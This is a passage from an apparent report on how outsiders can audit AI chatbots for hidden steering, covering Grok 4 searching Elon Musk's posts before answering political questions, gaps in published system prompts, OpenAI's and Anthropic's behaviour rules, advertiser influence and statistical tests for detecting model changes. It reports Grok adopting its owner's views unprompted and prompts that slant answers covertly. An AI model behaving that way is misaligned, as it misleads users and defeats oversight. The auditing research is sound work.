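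The auditor also needs access to the model the prompt was written for. Many of the 2025 edits were written for Grok 3. Timoneda collected answers from that model in February 2026, but outsiders can no longer query it, so they can't run new prompt swaps on it.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Grok 4 behaved in a way that its visible prompt didn't explain. On 10 July 2025, a day after Grok 4's release, the data scientist Jeremy Howard posted a video of himself asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. He demanded a one-word answer. The caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared. Gizmodo reported that Grok referred to 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

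MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that, by Howard's count, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views. If both reports describe the same answer, at least 25 of the web pages were also about Musk.

Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he got the same result on his first attempt. Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and again answered "Israel". Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* adds that the news site TechCrunch saw similar searches on immigration and abortion.

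Grok didn't look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, and The Decoder inferred that it looked them up only for political or social judgments. That is probably too narrow, since AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found that Grok also did so when asked "Should we colonize Mars?" Because Musk runs a rocket company, a chatbot with any owner would have an obvious reason to look up his views on Mars, but much less reason to look up his views on abortion.

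The search records are stronger evidence than the comments Grok generated alongside them. Grok's interface listed its searches and the posts it had found, so readers could see what it had done. A comment such as "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", which Engadget quotes, is generated text and may not describe the real cause of Grok's behavior.

Grok readily repeated its system prompt to Willison. Neither that text nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk, so Willison found no evidence there for the simplest explanation, an instruction to follow him. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for Grok's because it "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

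He then changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support". This time Grok ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. The difference fits his guess, though it comes from a single run. In another user's run of the original question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. On 13 July a developer's comment appeared in Grok's prompt, saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was on its way, as The Decoder reported. On 15 July xAI stated that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. The line it added that day, which Willison (2025) reproduces, told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" instead of those stated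 beliefs.

This account is plausible, and the comment of 13 July matters because it places the cause in the model rather than the prompt. But it doesn't explain why Grok, having no opinion, adopted its owner's instead of declining to choose. Perhaps xAI's training had rewarded answers that Musk would like, or Grok had absorbed the many public descriptions of it as Musk's chatbot. Willison would have found the same visible prompt in either case.

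The case shows that a model can favour its owner without any explicit instruction. It is weak evidence that anybody at xAI wanted this, and Willison thought there was a good chance it was unintended. An audit of the prompt alone would probably have missed the problem. Lin and colleagues checked each prompt for instructions that work against users and found six in Grok 2's and none in Grok 4's.

Removing the 15 July line from the system prompt and asking the question again would have shown whether xAI ever made the promised fix to the model. If the searches resumed, the line had only been suppressing behavior that was still in the weights.

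### What a published prompt leaves out

| Missing from the published text | Documented example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Values learned in training | Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Behaviour that no line of the prompt explains |
| Filters | The classifiers that Anthropic runs on requests to Claude | Refusals or notices on narrow subjects |
| Text added for some users or features | Claude's rules for ending a conversation | The model follows rules that readers can't find |
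| Edits the developer didn't post | The instructions xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts | A leaked copy or a later admission |

Particular features can add substantial text to the core prompt. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention Claude's ability to end a conversation, but Claude described detailed rules for it to Willison. According to Claude, separate blocks of instructions on subjects such as memory and web search follow the core prompt when a user has those features on. This is only the model's own account, but Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for chats with web search. That omission is unfortunate because an instruction about which sources to trust, like the one that protected Musk and Trump, would matter most in those chats.

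A published prompt history can omit edits even when the developer intends to publish everything. In the Hacker News discussion, Howard said that xAI's public collection was not synchronized with the prompts in use. Willison concluded that xAI was updating it by hand, and urged the company to make each new prompt appear there automatically. As long as a person has to remember to post each edit, a public history with no suspicious lines doesn't prove that the developer never used any.

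Some checks support the published texts. *Just Ask* (2026) took prompts that models had repeated and compared them with xAI's published text and with instructions in the Claude Code software. It treated the matches as evidence that prompts obtained this way are real. The axolotl did the same for one passage of Claude's prompt. But nobody appears to have independently verified that the text published by xAI or Anthropic is the complete prompt running on the company's servers.

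Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would keep the text confidential and publish only whether it passed. The auditors would have to keep checking after release, because a developer can replace an approved prompt within hours.

### Reading the edits

A dated history of a system prompt can show a correction quite clearly when the new text contains facts that others can check. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The training of a later model, Claude Opus 5, did not cover these events, and Anthropic added a notice with the dates to its prompt, which Willison reproduces. In the notice, Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm the events and to describe the controls fairly without offering opinions. Anthropic had an interest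 in how Claude described the episode, and the notice refers users to the company's statement for more, but a reader can compare the dates with government records.

Other edits are easy to misread without knowing what changed in the weights. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and gave his inauguration date. Anthropic deleted this for Opus 4.7. Willison points out that the older model's training data ended too early for it to be sure who was president, while the newer model's reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. Anthropic removed the statement because the newer model no longer needed it, and Claude's answer about who was president probably stayed the same. A reader who saw only the two prompts might suspect a political motive.

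The timing of a prompt edit can suggest a motive but can't prove it. Fable 5.1's prompt gained a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over its use of lyrics in training. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The publishers weren't sponsors, but the same reasoning would apply if an advertiser had complained. However, the new section arrived with a new model, and the same update changed Claude's rules on illegal drugs and rude users, so the edit may have been made then because of the release, even if the lawsuit was the reason for adding a section on lyrics.

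## Do published rules of behaviour make steering visible?

A system prompt shows what a developer told its model to do, but rarely the principle behind each instruction. Some developers publish behaviour specifications that state such principles, so outsiders can check whether an edit follows from one that was already public.

The longest-running example is OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that publishing such a document helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

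### Checking one edit against a rule

Suppose that in November 2025 an investor in OpenAI complained that ChatGPT favoured higher taxes on the rich, and that a new model soon answered the question differently. This case is invented, but the Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) does have a rule that covers it, with "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" as an example. An auditor could proceed as follows.

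1. **Find the version that was public before the complaint.** Here it is the October version, which the investor's complaint can't have influenced.
2. **Find the rule and its exceptions.** On questions with several reasonable positions, the model should describe the significant views fairly and give the strongest arguments for each. Users and developers can explicitly ask for one side. The auditor therefore tests ChatGPT without custom instructions or stored memories.
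3. **Compare both answers with the rule.** Suppose the old answer gave three arguments for higher taxes and one weak argument against. If the new answer makes a good case for each side, the edit followed the rule. If it gives only the arguments against, the rule can't justify it.
4. **Look for the same fault in the other direction.** The old model may also have given a one-sided answer that the investor liked, perhaps on cutting corporate taxes. The rule requires the same repair there.
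5. **Check later versions of the rule.** If OpenAI rewrote the rule after the edit so that it fitted the new answer, the new wording is no defence.

If the new answer is balanced, the edit was a correction, whatever the investor wanted. The fourth step concerns the motive. A developer that corrected only the answer its investor disliked would have applied a good rule selectively, and the reversal test is meant to detect that.

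The rule is less useful for detecting small changes. OpenAI also asks the model to give each view attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported it is. Economists disagree about how much taxes on the rich discourage investment, so OpenAI could defend an answer that gave either side somewhat more space.

An answer that breaks a published rule doesn't prove steering. OpenAI lists several innocent reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training can lag behind a new version, it can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, it can't cover every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. The Model Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to reach within about three months, so some mismatches are normal. Models are also supposed to follow the version of the Model Spec they were trained on, which outsiders may not be able to identify.

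Published rules are more useful when retraining replaces an answer with a refusal, because tests of accuracy and equal treatment can both miss that change. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model never to avoid a topic only because it was sensitive or controversial. One of its examples of a violation was a reply to a question about Tiananmen Square that described the square's history but left out the 1989 massacre. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to give that reply, an outsider could have cited the company's own example as evidence that it had broken its rules.

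However, this rule was only a "guideline", the weakest of the five levels of authority in the Model Spec, so context alone could override it. The rule on objectivity was one level higher, and only an explicit instruction could override it. A business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can also tell it to avoid politics.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It mostly describes the character and values Claude should have rather than listing rules, but it covers many of the same topics as the Model Spec. The table gives the default behaviour each company asks for.

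| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contested politics | Describe the significant views and generally take no stance on moral questions | Give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally don't volunteer opinions on divisive issues |
| Factual accuracy | Emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support, without false neutrality | State clear evidence plainly even if it is unwelcome, without false balance |
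| The company's interests | Don't pursue revenue for OpenAI, and criticize the company when asked | Consider harm that Claude's own conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight |
| Who can change the political default | Users and developers, explicitly | Businesses that build on Claude, within limits |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar rules on how their models should handle politics and facts. A retrained GPT or Claude model would break those rules if it began to favour one party without being asked to, or to treat a settled fact as an open question.

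The rules on company interests are weaker than they first appear. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the legal, financial and reputational harm its actions could cause the company. OpenAI's document opens with three goals, one of which is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says these goals aren't instructions to the model but should help settle ambiguous cases. Either company could cite such a passage to justify removing an answer that had embarrassed it.

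The rules do allow one fairly strict test. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is supposed to comply with a request to criticize the company for not releasing all its models openly. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise help with a critical news story about Anthropic if it would help with one about another company. An auditor can therefore ask each model for the same criticism of its own developer and of a competitor. If the answers about the developer became gentler after an update while those about the competitor stayed the same, neither document would justify the change.

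OpenAI has also promised that, in consumer products such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (its name for instructions it adds itself) to "intentionally compromise objectivity". An instruction like the leaked one that protected Musk and Trump in Grok would plainly break this promise. The promise doesn't cover a slant introduced through training, although such a slant would still conflict with the rule on objectivity. The word "intentionally" also makes a breach harder to prove, because outsiders would need evidence of what OpenAI meant to do.

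OpenAI gives its business customers much more freedom. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model is supposed to do so even though the user may not know about the instruction. A large customer can therefore steer the answers in its own product without breaking the Model Spec. An auditor who found a slant in such a product would have to rule out the customer's instructions as the cause before blaming OpenAI.

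Other companies have given outsiders less to examine. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (Chan) counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published a specification. Google DeepMind wrote rules for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, but Chan found it unclear whether they still apply to its models. Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

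The public standard for Meta's Llama 4 was mainly the goal Meta announced with its results. xAI published a risk management framework and, for a time, system prompts. Chan notes that the August 2025 version of the framework described no measures against unauthorized changes to the system prompt, although three months earlier xAI had blamed such a change for Grok's remarks about South Africa.

Regulators may be able to check more companies than the public can. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter have to submit their specifications to the AI Office. US agencies can ask vendors for related information under the federal purchasing rules, but only about truthfulness and political neutrality.

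### OpenAI's reorganization of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Under these, its models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The company also removed most of its detailed style guidance and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

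The position on neutrality changed little. In the old version, objectivity was a default that users and developers could override only explicitly. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default in the new version and people can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't guess which one a user would prefer.

That last point matters because ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use memories and other context to interpret what people want. A model could easily start giving conservative answers to a user whose old chats suggest conservative views. An auditor can treat such drift in answers to political questions as a departure from the rules rather than as good service.

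OpenAI's promise about system messages and company interests appears to still be in place. It is one of the commitments OpenAI calls red-line principles. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged. The order in which the model should obey OpenAI, developers and users also stayed essentially the same.

The new emphasis on intent could still affect how a model treats its own maker, because faithfulness now includes understanding what OpenAI really wants, as well as what developers and users want. The old version already told the model to consider OpenAI's "plausible implicit goals" when interpreting instructions, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions without any visible instruction to do so, which shows how a model's guesses about its maker can end up in its answers. A GPT model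 that guessed at OpenAI's commercial wishes could go wrong in a similar way.

OpenAI has included a safeguard against this in the new text, warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions. The model may point out what a person might prefer on reflection, but it shouldn't act as if the person had already decided.

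Relying more on judgment makes departures harder to prove on some subjects but not others. An unrequested campaign speech would break the rules on objectivity in either version. It is harder to show that a model misjudged what a user wanted, because two careful readers may disagree about what good judgment required. One of OpenAI's principles for writing the Model Spec is that readers should be able to agree on whether an answer clearly follows or breaks the rules. Rules about intent will probably meet that standard less often than rules about particular kinds of answer.

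Worked examples could make up for some of this, since they show how OpenAI applies a principle. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. If that is right, outsiders have lost some of their best evidence about the cases that depend most on judgment. The problem is greater with Anthropic's constitution, because it relies more on character and less on fixed rules.

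### Can vague rules excuse any edit?

A sceptic could argue that published rules constrain nothing. "Fair", "balanced" and "helpful" are flexible words, and a company with lawyers and a communications department can use them to justify almost any change to a model. The company can also change the rules. OpenAI treats a mismatch between a model's behaviour and the Model Spec as a serious bug, but it may fix the bug by changing either one.

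Chan adds that publishing evidence of compliance could make the problem worse. A developer under pressure to show that its models follow its rules has a reason to make those rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. It could also respond to public criticism by rewriting the rules without changing the model. A company with a secret arrangement to favour a sponsor is also unlikely to disclose it in its published rules.

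Dated versions of published rules limit what a company can later claim about them. OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". The company could remove the Tiananmen example, but it couldn't credibly claim that the October 2025 version had permitted the evasive answer. If it removed the example shortly before a model began to evade the question, the timing would be evidence of steering.

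To spot steering through published rules, outsiders have to read the versions themselves. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put new versions in a public repository without writing a blog post for every update. Its update notes can also be brief. The note of 18 August 2026 lists clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, along with "a few other small changes and copy edits". The guidance on premises could affect many political answers, such as the reply to someone who asks why an election was stolen. An auditor comparing answers from July and September 2026 would need the text from before and after this revision.

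Published rules exclude crude edits, such as those that make a model refuse to discuss a sensitive subject, advocate a view unprompted or give its developer special protection. Several of the best-documented cases of suspected steering were of this kind. No published rule determines subtler matters of emphasis, such as whether the case against a wealth tax should take up 40 or 60 percent of an answer.

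A public rulebook also makes leaked documents more revealing. OpenAI says that the Model Spec omits some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. If a leak revealed a secret guideline telling human raters to prefer answers that favoured an investor, it would also show that this statement was false.

### How closely do models follow the rules?

If models often broke their published rules by accident, outsiders could infer little about the developer's motives from one more violation after an edit. They therefore need a baseline measurement of how often models ordinarily comply.

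In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Researchers reviewed each conversation and wrote or checked a short note on what compliance would mean in it. GPT-5 Thinking then scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant answers |
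|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, but part of it is because Guo and Wolfe judged older models by rules OpenAI wrote later. The difference between the two newest Thinking models is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking came first, but it also graded the answers and may have favoured ones like its own. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against sample answers that people had labelled, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

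The overall score is a poor detector of steering. The test has 596 conversations for 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. If an update made a model fail every conversation on one point, such as a rule about criticizing OpenAI, its overall score would fall by less than half a percentage point. Guo and Wolfe describe the test as a low-resolution view, and it uses simple everyday requests instead of attempts to trick the model. An auditor looking for steering would need to ask the model many more questions about the few rules that affect the sponsor, both before and after the edit.

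Researchers outside OpenAI have found similar gaps between rules and behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines, using prompts generated for each statement. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. Each developer's own models judged the answers, on the reasoning that a model should at least follow its developer's rules as judged by that developer's models. This is a sensible minimum, but a model and a judge trained by the same company could share a bias that the test would miss.

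Some of these failures come from the rules themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values and compared twelve leading models' answers. They found more than 70,000 scenarios in which the models clearly diverged. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec much more often in these scenarios than elsewhere, and the researchers traced many of the problems to contradictions and ambiguities in its text. The AI models used as judges agreed only moderately about which answers complied.

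That disagreement between judges makes it harder to show that a developer has broken its rules. If three competent judges read the same rule and reach different verdicts, the developer can reasonably defend its own reading. An auditor will have a stronger case if the judges agree on the question, ideally one close to a published example, and if the change is large compared with the model's ordinary rate of failure.

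### Advertisers and ChatGPT's answers

Paying sponsors pose the same problem as political pressure. In January 2026, shortly before it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI pledged that the ads would not influence answers and would be separate and clearly labelled. A related rule in the Model Spec, at its highest level of authority, already banned the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In the rule's example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model is supposed to explain that the free plan may be enough.

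The clearest breach of the pledge would be recommending a product because its maker had bought advertisements. Leaving out an advertiser's safety problems or dropping a cheaper competitor from a list would also be a breach. Choosing an advertisement to match an answer is different, because the advertisement doesn't influence the answer.

OpenAI says its rule on revenue commits it to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Longer conversations create more room for advertisements, so a model trained to keep people talking could serve advertisers without ever favouring a brand. But OpenAI has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as "non-beneficial". It could defend longer conversations as a sign that people find the product useful, as it has done with daily visits.

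An independent test would have to separate the effect of advertising from everything else that changes a recommendation. Suppose ChatGPT recommended a brand of running shoe in 20 of 100 trials before the company began advertising on ChatGPT, and in 35 of 100 afterwards. Good reviews might explain the increase, so the test should also track similar brands that didn't advertise. If those brands went from 20 to 22 over the same period, the advertiser gained 13 more recommendations than they did.

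Even this gain could have an innocent cause. A company that starts to advertise in ChatGPT has probably launched a wider campaign, which would put more favourable pages into the search results that ChatGPT uses. The auditor could repeat the questions with search turned off, or supply the same reviews each time. The auditor could also compare free accounts with paid ones that show no advertisements, provided that both use the same model. If the advertiser's advantage appeared only in the accounts with advertisements, and grew when the company spent more, OpenAI would find it hard to explain as a coincidence.

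This kind of test could still miss favouritism that OpenAI had trained into the model for every account. To look for that, an auditor would have to ask the model versions from before and after the advertising deal the same questions. These would need to include questions that invite criticism of the advertiser as well as requests for recommendations.

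## How can an outsider show that a model has changed at all?

The running-shoe test needs 100 trials before and after a suspected edit because a single answer shows very little. Yet public accusations of steering often rest on two screenshots, one from before and one from after. Suppose a chatbot takes a side on a wealth tax in 30 percent of its answers and stays neutral in the rest. If two people ask it the same question a minute apart, 42 percent of the time one will get a neutral answer and the other won't (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the model hasn't changed.

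Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. A model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can turn this randomness down, but the probabilities also fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities kept shifting slightly around an average (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). One reason is that servers process many users' requests together, so one request can affect the calculations for another.

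A chatbot's answer can also vary with the wording of the question, the user's account and the date. America.gov gave reporters in different states different answers about the 2020 election on the same morning. Grok 4 wrote a balanced answer about Israel and Palestine after Willison changed "do you" to "should one" in the question. A chatbot may also draw on a user's earlier conversations, or on web pages that appeared after the first screenshot.

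A real change can be just as hard to see. *Don't Change My View* compares two answers about abortion policy that one model gave under different system prompts. Under a neutral prompt, the model listed areas of agreement and disagreement. Under a prompt that asked it to reflect conservative Christian values without mentioning its faith, it emphasized protecting "the most vulnerable" and supporting alternatives such as adoption. A user who saw only the second answer might find it reasonable and not suspect that a prompt had shaped it.

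### Reshuffling the answers

Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett, who made that comparison, look for such changes with a permutation test. If a model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so reassigning them at random should make little difference. Kröger and Barkett adapted the test from a method Levin and colleagues developed to find out whether a company was using someone else's system prompt.

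1. Choose a set of questions and keep their wording fixed. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions for each experiment.
2. Ask every question several times before the suspected edit and the same number of times after it.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model calculates from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
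4. Average the "before" lists and the "after" lists, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.
5. Pool the answers to each question, divide them at random into two new groups of equal size, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times. Reshuffling within each question ensures that both groups always contain the same mix of questions.
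6. Count how often a random division produces a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. That share is the p-value.

If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the auditor concludes that the model's answers have changed. A higher p-value doesn't rule out a change, because a small one may take more answers to detect.

In a simple example, each answer is a single number and the auditor measures the gap between the average answers before and after the edit. Suppose one question produces 1, 2 and 3 before the edit and 7, 8 and 9 afterwards, so the averages are 2 and 8 and the gap is 6. There are 20 ways to split the six answers into a first and a second group of three. Only two of them, the real split and the same split with the groups swapped, have a gap as large as 6. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

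With three answers on each side, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers, so this auditor could never get a p-value below 2/20, or 0.1, however drastic the edit. With five answers on each side, there are 252 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Adding questions helps even more because the auditor reshuffles the answers to each question separately. Five questions with three answers on each side allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations.

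Kröger and Barkett tried the test, with a threshold of 0.05, on system prompts they had edited themselves. They also compared answers from identical prompts, where any alarm would be false.

| Edit to the system prompt | Model | Edits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a religious or secular worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Adds a religious or secular worldview | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
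| Adds a religious or secular worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Adds sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political scandal | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Adds sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political scandal | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Adds sympathy for a conspiracy theory or political scandal | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Rewrites Grok 4's published prompt with a conservative Christian outlook | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

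Altogether, the test detected 444 of 454 edits and produced 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons, when about ten were expected at a threshold of 0.05. The most impressive results came from prompts that told the model to let a conspiracy belief, such as that NASA staged the Moon landing, influence its answers without stating it. The questions were about ordinary politics, such as economic inequality and schools. However, many of the edited prompts also gave the model a personality, such as that of a trusted member of a close-knit community, so the test may have detected a new tone as much as new opinions.

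The Grok 4 result is narrower than it looks, because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one altered version of the prompt and all 37 detections are of the same edit. They didn't test retraining. Comparing averages can also hide a change. If a model switches from moderate answers to strongly left-wing ones half the time and strongly right-wing ones the other half, the average may barely move.

### Testing a hundred topics

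An auditor who doesn't know which subjects matter to a sponsor will want to test many of them. If the auditor tests 100 topics at a threshold of 0.05 and the model hasn't changed, about five will produce false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99 percent. If one of those topics is a car company that belongs to the model's owner, it will be easy to build a convincing story of steering around it. Repeating a single test causes the same problem, and someone who checks one topic every week for a year should expect two or three false alarms.

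The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 topics it becomes 0.0005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent or less. But the auditor then needs more data. With one question per topic, the p-value can't fall that low without at least eight answers on each side, and the test will miss more small but real changes. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

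The auditor can also treat the first round as a search and retest the flagged topics with new answers. Most likely, none of the five false alarms will recur. The auditor needs new answers from both versions, because an unusual first batch from the old version may have caused the alarm. Whichever method the auditor uses, the published result should include the number of topics tested, since five alarms mean much more in a test of ten topics than in a test of 100.

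### When another test works better

The permutation test can respond to any difference in the text. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more focused test for auditors who already know which behaviour matters. It requires a program that scores one behaviour in each answer from 0 to 1, such as how strongly the answer criticizes the developer's owner. The auditor gives the old and new models a series of prompts and treats the scores as the outcome of a bet.

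An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that the two models' scores will differ in the way that earlier prompts suggested. If *b* is the old model's score and *b*′ the new model's, the bettor's wealth *W* changes as follows:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns how to bet from the earlier prompts, and the tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor is willing to ignore. If the model has changed by no more than ε, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and declare a change as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the wealth grows by an average of 1 percent per prompt, this takes about 300 prompts.

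This test's guarantee holds however often the auditor looks, so it avoids the false alarms that come from repeating an ordinary test every week. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same kind of accumulating evidence to monitor models continuously through their APIs.

Richter and colleagues tried their test on three small downloadable models. They removed the models' safety training in stages and scored how toxic the answers were. For Llama 3, they detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80 percent of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5 percent for all three models. In another experiment, they set the test to ignore differences no larger than the one they had measured when changing only the sampling settings. They could still detect versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks such as translation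 and writing code.

This test suits an auditor who suspects a particular kind of change and wants to ignore trivial ones. But its accuracy depends on the program that scores the answers, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to find very isolated changes. If an edit softened only the answers about one investor, the test would miss it among hundreds of prompts on other subjects.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, address a broader question, which is whether two sets of answers come from the same model at all. Their test needs no scoring program because it compares the raw text. Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The test measures

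average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new).

The result is close to zero if old answers resemble new ones as much as answers from the same version resemble each other, and larger if they don't. Reshuffling can again give the p-value. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate for altered models was 77.4 percent. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money.

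Gao and colleagues then tested four of Meta's Llama models as sold by nine companies in the summer of 2024. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. This makes the test a good way to check whether a company serves the model it advertises, provided the auditor has the original for comparison. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, cautions that the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

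The test's sensitivity is also a drawback for someone investigating steering. When Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, they could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A test of political answers could therefore flag an update meant to improve programming.

### Finding out when a model changed

These tests cost too much to run every hour on every model, but an auditor can use a cheaper one as an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues request a single word of output and record the probabilities of the most likely words, which some APIs return. They estimate that checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 API services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was to Grok 4, and none were to OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own service. When they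 asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from a model's text alone. The researchers developed it because only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, revealed the probabilities of possible next words. They search for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change in the weights can then make one of the words stop appearing. In 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of the 53 services they monitored. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model.

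An alarm of this kind can show quite precisely when a model changed, but not why. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The change to Grok 4 might likewise have come from new hardware. After an alarm, it makes sense to repeat the slower political tests, but this requires answers from before the change for comparison.

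### When the old model is gone

Outsiders may soon be unable to collect those earlier answers. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models act as a venture capital investor. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles. Facchini tested each model on each profile 25 times. Including later tests on five more pitches, Facchini sent 248,400 requests in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

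Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. GPT-4.1 gave different results even though Facchini requested the same dated snapshot and used the same prompts. In 2025 it had favoured founders with French names over those with white American names, and a year later it no longer did. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

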